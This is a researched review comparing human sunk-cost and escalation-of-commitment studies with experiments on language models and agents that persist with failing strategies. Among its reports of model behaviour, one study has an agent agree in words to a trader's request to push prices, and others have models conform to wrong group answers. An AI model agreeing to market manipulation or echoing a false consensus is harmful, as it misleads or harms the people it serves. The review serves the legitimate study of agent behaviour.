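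The results from Station and PostTrainBench are compatible. A 60-round research project can include several changes of method, which Lim and colleagues would count as changes of strategy. Station also keeps six agents from three companies working on different directions, so one agent's persistence does less harm when the others explore alternatives. On PostTrainBench, a single agent works alone, so no other agent can compensate if it stays with a poor strategy.

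### Which human account fits lock-in

Mental set fits best of the three human accounts, because an agent returns to the same default in run after run, whatever the task, as an expert returns to a familiar method. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes similar behavior in a long-running agent. When the agent searched the literature, it kept returning to a few well-known papers, which the study attributes to what the model learned in training. It also never proposed several of the directions listed in its brief.

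The agents asked to reconsider resemble the chess players who kept looking at the familiar mate, except that the chess players had not seen the better move. The HumanEval agent had already written the scripts for reinforcement learning, so its behavior is closer to the perseverative errors of Milner's patients. Mental set can explain where the first strategy comes from, but it does not easily explain why an agent rejects an alternative it already knows about.

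The human and agent studies match only loosely. People usually abandon a familiar method when it plainly fails, as most chess players did when the familiar move was a blunder, but agents in Codex and OpenCode seldom changed strategy even when they solved almost no AIME problems. The cause is also uncertain, because an agent may default to supervised training on the scaffold's instructions or because it reasonably judges that reinforcement learning might not finish in time. A test like the altered chess position would remove supervised training and check whether the agent uses the alternative well.

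Training cannot be the whole explanation either. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes eight independent runs on one research task that settled into five different groups of ideas and kept to them. Some reached much better solutions than others, and the weaker runs spent their time refining what they had. If the model's habits alone determined the approach, the runs should have settled on the same ideas, so something early in each run must also matter. The agents kept their approaches even though the scaffold periodically condensed their histories, so trimming the context was not enough to make them change. But a summary can still preserve the chosen approach, and so can the agent's files.

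Design fixation fits less well, because the PostTrainBench task does not show agents an example solution to copy. The agents with added experience did have a library of recipes, but much of it concerned reinforcement learning, and the HumanEval agent stayed with supervised training anyway. An agent could instead fixate on its own early work. Yu and colleagues found that agents continued from their best model so far 322 times and started again from the base model 133 times. Continuing saves time under a ten-hour limit, so it may be sensible. Nobody has removed an agent's first script or model partway through a run to see whether the agent changes strategy.

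If agents showed escalation of commitment, they would persist more after investing more. Lim and colleagues remark that their agent kept to its strategy "especially after the agent has invested substantial time and compute", but they did not test this. Their restarted runs weakly suggest otherwise. When the researchers asked the agents to reconsider, the GSM8K agent had finished only one training run and the HumanEval agent had produced eight models, yet both kept their strategies. In the 16 runs that changed algorithm, the first change came a median of 40% of the way through the experiments, so agents did not switch only at the start, when they had little invested. However, evidence against a strategy also accumulates with time, which could hide an effect of investment. Invented work histories like those of Xiao and Yu could help to separate the effect of investment from that of accumulating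 evidence.

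## Escalation of commitment in people

Unlike mental set and design fixation, escalation of commitment depends on how much people have already put into the failing project and who chose it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote a United States senator who defended a waterway project in 1981 by arguing that stopping after spending $1.1 billion would mishandle taxpayers' money. The decision should have depended only on the cost of the remaining work and the value of the finished waterway.

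### Staw's investment case

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play the part of a manager who invests a company's money. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, later reused the text of the case, which has two stages:

1. The company's income is falling, and its directors decide to put extra money into developing either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some participants choose between the two. Others read that someone else has already chosen.
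2. Participants see the results for the next five years. For half of them, the chosen line has become profitable while the other still loses money. For the other half, the chosen line is the one still losing money. Participants then divide a further $20 million between the two lines as they like.

Staw varied whether participants had chosen the line themselves and whether it then succeeded, which gave four groups. Those who had chosen a line that failed gave it the most money, far more than people who had inherited the same failure from someone else.

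Staw explains escalation as self-justification. People who have chosen badly do not want to admit it, and investing more lets them keep treating the choice as sensible. If results later improve, the choice will seem to have been right. Newcomers and people whose choice succeeded have no bad choice of their own to justify.

Giving money to a losing line is not necessarily a mistake, because the next million spent on research may earn more there than in a healthy line. But this applies equally to the people who chose the line and to those who inherited it, so it can't explain why the two groups gave different amounts. That difference is the evidence of bias, although it doesn't show which group was wrong, since the newcomers may have given too little.

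The result has been hard to repeat. Białek and colleagues analysed answers from 365 Polish speakers and found no significant effect of responsibility, either alone (p = 0.83) or in combination with bad results (p = 0.70). Participants gave somewhat more to the line that was doing well. Only 11% split the money evenly, so most of them probably weren't answering carelessly. However, the study left out one step of the original, in which the responsible participants wrote a short justification of their first choice, because the researchers reasoned that writing it would also improve people's memory of the case. Leaving it out may have weakened the effect, if the effect depends on people feeling that they have to justify themselves.

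Other attempts to repeat the experiment have done a little better. FORRT's online record of such attempts, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one from 2022 with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Responsibility probably increases escalation in some settings, but the effect is less reliable than its fame suggests.

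### Theatre tickets and a radar-blank plane

Staw's participants were spending imaginary money. Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of real spending by having a university theatre sell season tickets at randomly assigned prices. Buyers paid the normal price of $15 or received a discount of $2 or $7, which the seller described as a promotion. Every ticket covered the same ten plays at no further charge.

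| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price attended more often than discount buyers in the first half of the season, but the gap disappeared in the second. The evidence is thin because the first-half differences were significant only on a one-tailed test, and price had no significant effect over the whole season. The $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than the $2 discount, although it left buyers with a much smaller sunk cost.

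The effect was much larger in a questionnaire. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine being president of an airline company that had nearly finished developing a plane invisible to radar when a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. The students had to decide whether to spend the last 10% of the research budget to finish the plane. Other students had to decide whether to spend the last $1 million of research funds on such a plane, which an employee had just proposed when the competitor's was already on sale. Arkes and Blumer later repeated both versions with the company described in the third person.

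| Who decides | Would invest: project 90% complete | Would invest: nothing spent yet |
|---|---|---|
| "You", the president | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| A company in the third person | 37 of 58 (64%) | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Personal involvement seems to matter, since 85% would finish their own plane and only 64% would finish someone else's. But most of the effect remained when the decision was somebody else's. The gap between the columns narrowed only from 69 points to 58, because the third-person wording also reduced support for the new project.

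In a separate experiment, students with a project under way were also slightly more optimistic, putting the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for students who had spent nothing. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing.

The two versions of the plane problem differ in more than sunk cost. In one, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, and in the other it pays for a whole plane, presumably an inferior one. Arkes and Blumer tried to remove this difference by raising the cost of the new project to $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 students would invest. But those students would have had to pay ten times as much for their plane as the students finishing one. No version offered an equally good plane for $1 million with nothing spent beforehand, so some of the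 gap in willingness to invest may reflect a sensible preference for the cheaper purchase.

Another of their questions has a similar problem. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of the 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, but so did 44 of 86 other students who imagined winning a free trip and choosing between the same two. The first group's choice looks like an attempt to get value from the larger payment, but the second group had paid nothing and may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

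### Five explanations and how to test them

Self-justification predicts that people escalate mainly when the failing choice was their own. Staw tested this by keeping the record of failure the same and changing who made the choice. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation among 257 undergraduates, but neither was necessary. Olivola (2018) found sunk-cost effects across eight experiments with 6,076 people when someone other than the decision maker had borne the cost. People were more likely to keep eating a bland cake, for example, if someone else had put time and money into it. They had no decision of their own to defend, so self-justification can't be the whole explanation.

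Loss framing comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer illustrate it with an example adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. Two friends have tickets to a football game when a blizzard begins. One won his ticket and the other paid $12 for his. Suppose that losing x dollars feels like −√x, that sitting through the storm is as bad as losing $16, and that the game is worth +4 on the same scale.

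- Friend who won the ticket: staying home is worth 0, and going is worth 4 − √16 = 0.
- Friend who paid $12: staying home is worth −√12 = −3.5, and going is worth 4 − √(12 + 16) = −1.3.

The winner has no preference, but the friend who paid wants to go, because the storm adds less pain on top of an existing loss. This happens only if he has not yet written off the $12. Otherwise, he would be indifferent too.

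Staw's experiment can't separate loss framing from self-justification, because people who inherit a failed investment may not regard it as their own loss. In a better test, quitting would be the riskier choice. Suppose finishing a project means a certain loss of $10 million, while selling it half-built gives an even chance of losing nothing or $20 million. Loss framing makes people more willing to take risks, so it predicts that they will sell, whereas self-justification predicts that they will still want to finish.

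Arkes and Blumer preferred the simpler explanation that people do not want to appear wasteful. To test it, they asked 89 students to imagine having bought two identical frozen dinners, one for $3 and one for $5, and having to eat one and throw the other away. Of the 89, 21 would eat the $5 dinner, 2 would eat the $3 dinner and 66 had no preference. The money is spent either way, and there is no gamble to take or failing project to complete, so the rule against waste fits these 21 answers better than the other explanations do. The test is mild because eating the more expensive dinner leaves the buyer no worse off.

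Another case shows that the rule can be costly. The owner of a printing company can buy a bankrupt rival's press for $10,000. It is 50% faster than the owner's press and costs half as much to run. When the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% of students would buy the rival's press, but only 53% would when the owner had just spent the $200,000 on a new press. The sunk cost made people less willing to spend more, because buying a second press would make the first look like a waste.

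Closeness to completion can also explain the radar-blank plane result, since the project with the sunk cost was 90% finished. People may want to finish what they have nearly finished, however much it has cost. An experimenter could test for a sunk-cost effect by describing two projects that each need $1 million more and promise the same return, one after $9 million of spending and the other after $2 million, and checking whether people prefer the first. To test whether completion matters in its own right, the experimenter could describe two projects with equal past spending and equal remaining costs, one as 90% complete and the other as 30% complete.

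Finally, people may continue in order to protect their reputation. If so, they should escalate less when nobody is watching. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, reports that escalation faded when social audiences or obligations disappeared, and that voters reward leaders who stay committed. If that is right, continuing a failing project may help a politician's career even when it is bad for the public. Olivola, however, found that it made no difference whether other people could see the participant honouring the sunk cost. The two may disagree because they studied different kinds of decision. Finishing a cake someone else baked could be a matter of private courtesy, while keeping to a joint plan shows partners that one is reliable.

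### Which factors hold up

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. Concern for reputation also contributed, as did conflicts of interest between managers and their organisations. No single explanation accounted for all the results. Jijie Wang pooled 20 laboratory experiments in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* and found a large effect of sunk costs.

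Combining studies averages out random error, but it can't remove a flaw the studies share. For example, many later experiments borrowed the airline problem, in which money spent and work completed vary together, so their effects can't be separated.

Recent experiments in which people spent real money or time have found smaller effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, charged 1,806 people different prices to enter an online task. Raising the price by $2 kept people on the task only about 1.1 minutes longer, or 0.09 standard deviations. They then ran an experiment on 11,328 YouTube videos, in which viewers could skip the opening advertisement immediately, after 5 seconds or after 10. The length of the wait had no significant effect on engagement overall, although a sunk cost effect would have made viewers who waited longer more committed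 to the video. More people left before the video began when the wait was longest.

Other researchers still find that some people stick with a clearly worse option. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work to earn a lottery, then offered to exchange it for a better one. About 23% kept the worse lottery. The researchers estimate that about a third of the effect comes from people's general tendency to value things more once they own them.

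Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the reverse when they made actual choices. The large effects in older studies may therefore reflect how people answer questions about investments more than how they invest.

### When continuing is reasonable

Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that many escalation experiments do not show that participants made an error, because the feedback they received was ambiguous. Simonson and Staw (1992) acknowledge this criticism, which they also attribute to Northcraft and Wolf. Five years of poor sales might mean that a product line is hopeless, or that its new products have not yet reached customers. If participants can't tell which, it may be sensible to invest more money while they wait for clearer results. Bowen's objection is weaker when two groups see identical feedback and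 behave differently, as in Staw's experiment, since the ambiguity is the same for both.

Past investment can also carry information about the future. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues (2007) that the amount already spent is irrelevant only when the chance of success at the next step stays constant. If a lost document is equally likely to be in any of ten boxes, the chance of finding it in the next box is 10% at the start and 50% after eight empty ones, so a person who has searched for longer has better reason to continue. When someone drills for oil in an unfamiliar field, each dry well instead suggests that the field is poor, so the chance of success falls.

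Garland, Sandefur and Rogers studied the drilling case with petroleum geologists in 1990, varying how many dry wells a company had already drilled in a field. After more dry wells, the geologists thought success less likely and were less willing to fund another, although the sunk cost was higher. Petroleum geologists know what a dry well means, whereas students deciding about an imaginary plane know little beyond what is in the story. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* lists this study among several in which the sunk cost effect weakened or disappeared when people could learn from results.

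Large public projects are also poor evidence of individual bias, because they can continue even if everyone involved ignores sunk costs. The British and French governments kept funding the Concorde airliner although they expected it to lose money, and the sunk-cost effect is sometimes called the Concorde fallacy. But *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* notes that political and legal obstacles had made it impossible for either government to pull out.

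### People who quit too early

Chip Heath showed in 1995 that sunk costs can also make people stop too soon. In an experiment with real money, participants behaved as if they had set a budget for an activity and stopped when it ran out, even when the next step was worth its cost. They set the budget by comparing the total they would spend with the total they could gain.

An invented example shows why counting money already spent is an error. Each attempt at a task costs $3 and has a 50% chance of winning $10. Someone who has failed three times has spent $9. A fourth attempt would bring their total to $12, which is more than the prize, so a person who counts past spending stops. But the fourth attempt costs only $3 and is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5 on average, so they should make it. Counting the $9 makes this person stop too early, while people who escalate make the same error and continue too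 long.

Heath proposed that people escalate when they have not set a budget or can't easily track their spending. This would help explain why people behave differently with money and time, since dollars are easier to count than scattered hours. It also means that a budget is an imperfect remedy for escalation, because it may make people stop too early instead.

### Remedies

Arkes and Blumer found little benefit from teaching people about sunk costs. They gave the ski-trip question to 61 students in an economics class that had already covered the concept, and an economics professor handed out the forms. A third of these students chose the more expensive trip, about the same proportion as among psychology students who had never taken economics.

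Simonson and Staw propose reducing the need for justification instead. An organisation can assure managers that a failed decision does not reflect on their ability, which lowers their need to justify it to themselves. It can also keep the decision confidential, so they have less need to justify it to others. Neither measure should help much if people escalate because they dislike waste or want to finish what they have started.

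Another option is to give the decision to someone else. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied commercial loans at a bank that did this and also monitored its lenders more closely. Both measures reduced escalation, but they also gave lenders a reason to hide problems. Some lenders avoided the measures by resisting a downgrade of a borrower's risk rating, and then committed more to that borrower.

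### What the human theory requires of its subject

Most explanations of escalation depend on something about the person who escalates. Self-justification requires a self, or at least a lasting sense that an earlier decision was one's own and reflects on one's ability. Sleesman, interviewed by Delaware Public Media, describes how an entrepreneur's identity becomes tied to a project. Reputation requires an audience whose opinion matters to the person. Loss framing can explain why people continue only if losses feel bad to them.

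Animal studies suggest that some sensitivity to past investment may not need a human sense of self, though the evidence conflicts. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes an experiment by Maestripieri and Alleva in which mother mice faced an intruder. Mothers who had raised eight pups but had only four left defended them no more fiercely than mothers who had raised four from the start, so they were responding to the current litter and not to past effort. However, *Sunk cost fallacy* cites a 2018 study suggesting that mice, rats and humans are all sensitive to sunk costs once they have decided to pursue a reward.

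A language model's record of its earlier steps could substitute for some of these requirements but may not for others. A model could learn the rule against waste from text without feeling anything about waste. Prospect theory's curve describes choices, so a model could also make the choices it predicts without experiencing losses. A test on machines therefore has to change one requirement at a time.

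| What the theory assumes | What to change in the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A self to justify | Attribute the same failed choice to the subject or to someone else | More investment after its own choice |
| An audience | Say that others will, or will not, see the decision | More investment when others will see it |
| Losses that feel bad | Make either continuing or quitting the gamble | It takes the gamble in both cases |
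| A dislike of waste | Vary only the price already paid for two identical items | It keeps the more expensive one |
| A wish to finish | Vary the share completed, with past spending and remaining cost equal | More investment nearer the end |

A positive result in the third row would show only that the subject's choices fit loss framing, not that it feels anything. In every row, the two versions need the same evidence about the project, remaining cost and alternatives, because otherwise the subject may reasonably choose differently between them. The test also needs some cases in which continuing is the better choice. Without them, a subject that always quits would get a perfect score, and the experimenter would miss the kind of error that Heath found, which is quitting too early.

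## Sunk-cost tests on language models

Studies of sunk-cost effects in language models have used investment cases, short vignettes, searches that lead to dead ends and a fishing game, and their results conflict. One model gave a failing product line slightly less money when it had chosen the line itself, the reverse of what Staw reported in people. The same model gave a failing division most of the budget when the prompt tied that division to the career of the executive the model was playing. Differences in prompt content explain much of the conflict.

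### A model as Staw's manager

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's case to o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. As in the original, the model either chose which of two product lines to fund or inherited a predecessor's choice, then saw the results and divided $20 million between the two lines. The table shows the average amount given to the line funded first, over 500 trials per cell.

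| | Line did badly | Line did well |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose the line | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| Predecessor chose the line | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The amount of money the model gave a line depended far more on the line's results than on who had chosen it. After bad results, the model gave a line it had chosen about $0.5 million less than one it had inherited, a small but statistically significant difference.

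Two features of the prompts may have encouraged this restraint. The first was an instruction to divide the money according to each line's likely future earnings, which is close to stating the rule for ignoring sunk costs. The second was a warning to the responsible model that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. The warning replaced a step in which Staw's participants wrote their names on the case materials. Being watched might make a person defend an old choice, but a model may treat the warning as a request for careful analysis.

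In a second experiment, o4-mini advised a vice president who had made the first investment. It endorsed none of 500 plans to put more money into a failing line, but only 12.6% of plans to move money out of one. After good results, it endorsed 86% of plans to move away from the successful line and 6% of plans to stay with it. When it decided alone, it gave successful lines more than 70% of the money. The advisory answers may therefore depend more on how the researchers worded or scored the question than on the investments.

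Barkett and colleagues also had two agents discuss the decision over three rounds of messages, always after a bad first choice. When one agent was the vice president and the other only advised, 46.2% of 249 discussions ended in what the researchers count as escalation. When the agents were equals, 249 of 251 did. A lone manager never gave more than $8 million of the $20 million to a failing line it had chosen, so discussion seems to have changed the outcome considerably. However, it is unclear how much money the agents moved, because the reported averages are inconsistent. The paper gives the average share of money for consumer products as 46.2% and 99.2% in the two groups, exactly the escalation rates. Those figures imply an average of about 73% over all 500 discussions, but the paper gives 48.7%.

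The last experiment gave the model strong reasons to escalate. The model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years while a competing division gained momentum. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, and the executive also faced a divorce, a child's college tuition and possible job loss. Across 2,000 trials, the model allocated an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget to the declining division.

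This experiment is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect:

- It had no version without the pressures. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, which is not what an executive without those pressures would necessarily choose.
- An executive with stock options in a division can profit from funding it even if the company loses, which is a conflict of interest.
- The prompt mentioned sunk costs and the executive's legacy, so the model may have been playing the part.
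- The reported quartiles imply that at least half of the answers were exactly 64.61% or 83.60%, so the 2,000 trials contain much less independent information than their number suggests.

### Whether the model knows the experiment

Staw's case is a classic, and Barkett and colleagues kept its dates of 1967 and 1972. As with the water jars, a model's training data may therefore include descriptions of the experiment, and the model could repeat either the original result or the textbook advice on avoiding the error. Researchers call this problem contamination.

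Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for contamination by running classic experiments in four versions. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook content or invented content with the same structure. The table gives results in percentage points for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

| Effect | Textbook content, unnamed | Textbook content, named | Invented content, unnamed | Invented content, named | People |
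|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 | about 37 |
| Framing | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 | about 50 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35 |

Conformity is the share of trials in which the model repeated an obviously wrong answer that several scripted participants had given. Framing is how much more often it chose a guaranteed outcome over a gamble when the prompt described the outcomes as gains instead of losses. Sunk cost is how much more often it continued a project when the prompt mentioned earlier investment.

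Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In some conforming answers, the model stated the correct length of a line and then followed the group anyway. Familiar content can also make an effect falsely seem to replicate. When the prompt named the experiment and gave Llama 3.3 70B an agreeable personality, the model conformed in 46% of trials with the textbook lines but only 4% with invented content.

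The sunk-cost effect was absent in every version. Bose also varied the model's personality, for twelve conditions of 160 responses each. The effect was exactly zero in nine of them and smaller than two points in the other three. The same model produced other effects on request, so the test could detect a human-like response. Naming sunk cost may work differently from naming conformity, because people are usually taught to ignore sunk costs.

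However, the model read in the vignettes that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. A model that follows this statement will stop whether or not the prompt mentions past spending, so both versions of the prompt will give the same result. Arkes and Blumer's students also read that a competitor had a better plane, yet most of them chose to finish their own, so the model did behave differently from people. But this shows only that the model followed a stated conclusion, not that it would have reached that conclusion by itself.

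Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro, which measured eleven biases in eight models and found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in all eight. For most of the biases, rewording the prompt added more uncertainty than random variation between answers did. A result of zero from 160 responses to a single scenario is therefore less reliable than the number of responses might suggest.

### Dead ends in an agent's record

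A vignette can describe years of investment in one sentence, but a research agent may have pages of its own failed work in its context. Xiao and Yu studied the second situation with 200 small fictional document collections, which they call worlds.

In one question, the agent had to find which organization the curator of an invented event founded. The correct route goes from the event to a delegation, then to the delegation's leader, who was the curator, and then to the organization. A second chain of documents starts with the event's organizing committee and leads to a different organization, without connecting to the answer. The agent could make up to 12 calls, each to search the collection or open a document.

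The researchers started the agent with no search history, ten searches along the dead-end chain, or ten searches that returned unrelated documents. The two ten-search histories had the same structure and nearly the same length. An agent counted as switching strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the correct route.

For a given model, let S be 1 in a world where the agent switched and 0 in a world where it did not. The switch rate over n worlds is

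p = (1/n) × ΣS

Let p₀, p_N and p_D be the rates after no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history. The total drop in switching then splits into two parts:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

Any long history reduces switching, an effect called context load, and dead-end content reduces it further. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Context load therefore accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and dead-end content accounts for the other 63.5.

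| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Drop from dead-end content (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
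| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

The drop was statistically significant for every model except MiniMax M2.5. But six of the nine models still switched in more than 90% of worlds, and only Qwen3-Next usually failed to switch.

The worlds were small, with at most 29 documents of about 17 words each, so the correct route was easy to find. Every model found it in every world when it started without a history. One good search anywhere in the trial counts as a switch, so the measure misses agents that wasted several calls before leaving the dead end. The effect could be bigger in a large research project with fewer clues about the alternative.

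The amount of earlier work affected the models differently. Qwen3-Next already switched much less after two dead-end steps, while the other models' switching fell less or not at all as the history grew from two steps to ten.

### Whether it matters whose work it was

If self-justification explained this persistence, an agent should be more willing to abandon a dead end that someone else had pursued. Xiao and Yu tested this by summarizing the dead-end searches in a message, one line per step. The message presented the summary either as the agent's own work so far or as a previous assistant's notes.

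The change in wording made no detectable difference for any of the ten models. For eight of them, the results rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the earlier work was someone else's, which is the opposite of what self-justification predicts, but the difference was not significant.

The ten null results are evidence against self-justification, but weaker evidence than they may seem, because only Qwen3-Next had room for a large effect. If the summaries affected GPT-5.6 Sol about as much as the full search records did, it stayed on the dead end in roughly 5% of worlds. Even if ownership caused half of those cases, the difference would be only 2.5 points, well within the five-point margin.

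The manipulation was also weaker than Staw's, because his participants made the first choice themselves, while the agents only read that they had done the work. An agent may treat that statement as information from the user, however it is worded.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that ownership can affect models' moral reasoning. The experiment gave models a position they had not originally favoured and attributed it to the model, the user or another AI. Models adopted the position far more often when the prompt called it "your" earlier judgment, though this effect was much weaker in newer models. The attribution did not affect whether models kept the position after seeing a counterargument. Ownership may thus influence which position a model adopts without making that position harder to abandon, which is the difficulty involved in escalation of commitment.

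Ownership can also affect what a model says more than what it does. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a UBS trader repeatedly asked an agent playing a Deutsche Bank trader to help push prices. Some versions showed the agent up to 45 of the bank's real past replies as if they were its own. This more than doubled how often it agreed in words, but did not change its trades. With ten runs per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on trading.

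People don't need to own a decision to show a sunk-cost effect either. In Arkes and Blumer's plane problem, most students would finish the project even when it belonged to somebody else. The null result for ownership therefore removes one explanation of the human effect but leaves others, such as a dislike of waste or a wish to finish.

### Persistence as an effect of the context

A simpler explanation is that the text in the context makes certain next steps more likely. A long record of searches about an organizing committee would make another search about that committee more likely, whoever ran the earlier ones. This would explain why dead-end content reduced switching while the ownership label did not, and why one sentence about past spending had no effect in Bose's vignettes.

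*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) provides similar evidence about goals. It exposed agents to a history that pulled them away from their assigned goal. Most of the models correctly identified the current goal but still failed to follow it. When the instructions reversed the goal, GPT and Gemini models adapted much better than Qwen and Claude models.

The dead-end histories could also have caused persistence by misleading the agents. The question asks for an organization, and the dead-end chain arrives at one. An agent may therefore conclude that it has almost found the answer and persist because of that wrong estimate, not because the earlier text makes similar searches more likely. The neutral history contains no such false lead. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding a line to the dead-end history stating that the organization has been ruled out. Agents that were merely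 misled should then switch.

The prompt may also have contributed. After the invented searches, it included an instruction to continue "from where you left off". An agent that followed it literally would continue down the dead end.

Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version without an invented history. They rigged the first five searches to return mostly dead-end documents, so the agent produced the failing work itself. After that, the search tool worked normally. Many agents stopped before they reached a normal search. The table shows five of the ten models.

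| Model | Reached a normal search | Switched, among runs that reached one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 85.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83.0% | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-Next | 12.5% | 96.0% |

Qwen3-Next usually stayed on the dead end after an invented history, but it switched in 24 of the 25 runs that reached a normal search. Haiku 4.5 switched in 93% of worlds after an invented history but in fewer than half of the runs here. An agent's response to an invented history may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats its own work. The comparison is rough because the runs that reached a normal search are not a random sample and this version had no neutral history as a baseline.

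Some models may also treat invented histories differently from real ones. Xiao and Yu could not run the tool-call histories on Claude Fable 5 because its safety system filters fabricated ones.

The invented steps also did not count against the agent's 12 calls, so the test measures the effect of a record of work more than the effect of using resources. To isolate the effect of using resources, an experimenter could keep the rest of the history the same and change only the stated computing time per step, for example from one minute to one hour. If agents persisted more after the hour-long steps, the account based on text alone would be incomplete.

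### Persistence in a fishing game

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people and five models on a game that Eleanor Holton and colleagues had designed to study why people stay with a goal too long. The player fills fishing nets, each with one kind of animal (crab, octopus or fish). Each turn offers different amounts of the three. Choosing the same animal adds to the net, but choosing another empties it first. The offers sometimes change sharply, so giving up a partly filled net can be the better choice.

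Suppose a net can hold 100 animals and already contains 60 crabs, and each turn offers 10 crabs or 40 octopuses. If the offers stay the same, the player needs four more turns to fill the net with crabs and three to start again with octopuses, so switching is better. If the offer were 20 octopuses, starting again would take five turns and the player should stick with crabs.

The measure is the indifference point, which is how much abandoning the net must be worth for the player to be equally likely to abandon it or stay. It is 0 for a perfect player, positive for one who stays too long and negative for one who leaves too early. Each model played 40 times.

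| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Not reported |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people, GPT-5 persisted more, and Centaur gave up too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those 10. Molinaro and colleagues changed the order of the options on every turn, so Claude was not just choosing whichever option was listed first.

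Models and people can get similar scores for different reasons. Qwen3 32B had a persistence score close to the human one but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. Holton's data are public, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been trained on them.

Another game in the same study suggests that some of this persistence is plain repetition. Each turn, players chose one of six potions and tried to find its recipe. They lost no progress by switching potions, so a sunk cost could hardly explain staying. People chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did so 93% of the time. GPT-5 was usually repeating a recipe that worked, since 87% of its attempts succeeded. Claude kept choosing the same potion even though only 7% of its attempts succeeded.

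The main study tested models from 2025, but GPT-5.4, a newer model, behaved similarly in an exploratory trial. It played the potion game through a web browser, as people had. It repeated its choice 84% of the time and succeeded in 27% of attempts.

### Conditions for escalation that the tests covered

Human escalation depends on past spending and, less reliably, on responsibility and an audience. The tests on models covered these conditions unevenly.

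| Test | Who made the earlier choice | Past investment | Audience | Included cases where staying was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone manager | Varied | Fixed | Present only when the model was responsible | Yes |
| Executive under pressure | Always the model's character | Fixed | Implied by the threat to reputation | No |
| Vignettes | Not varied | Mentioned or left out | Not varied | No |
| Search agents | Varied by a label | 0 to 10 steps | None | No |
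| Fishing game | Always the player | Grew as the net filled | None | Yes |

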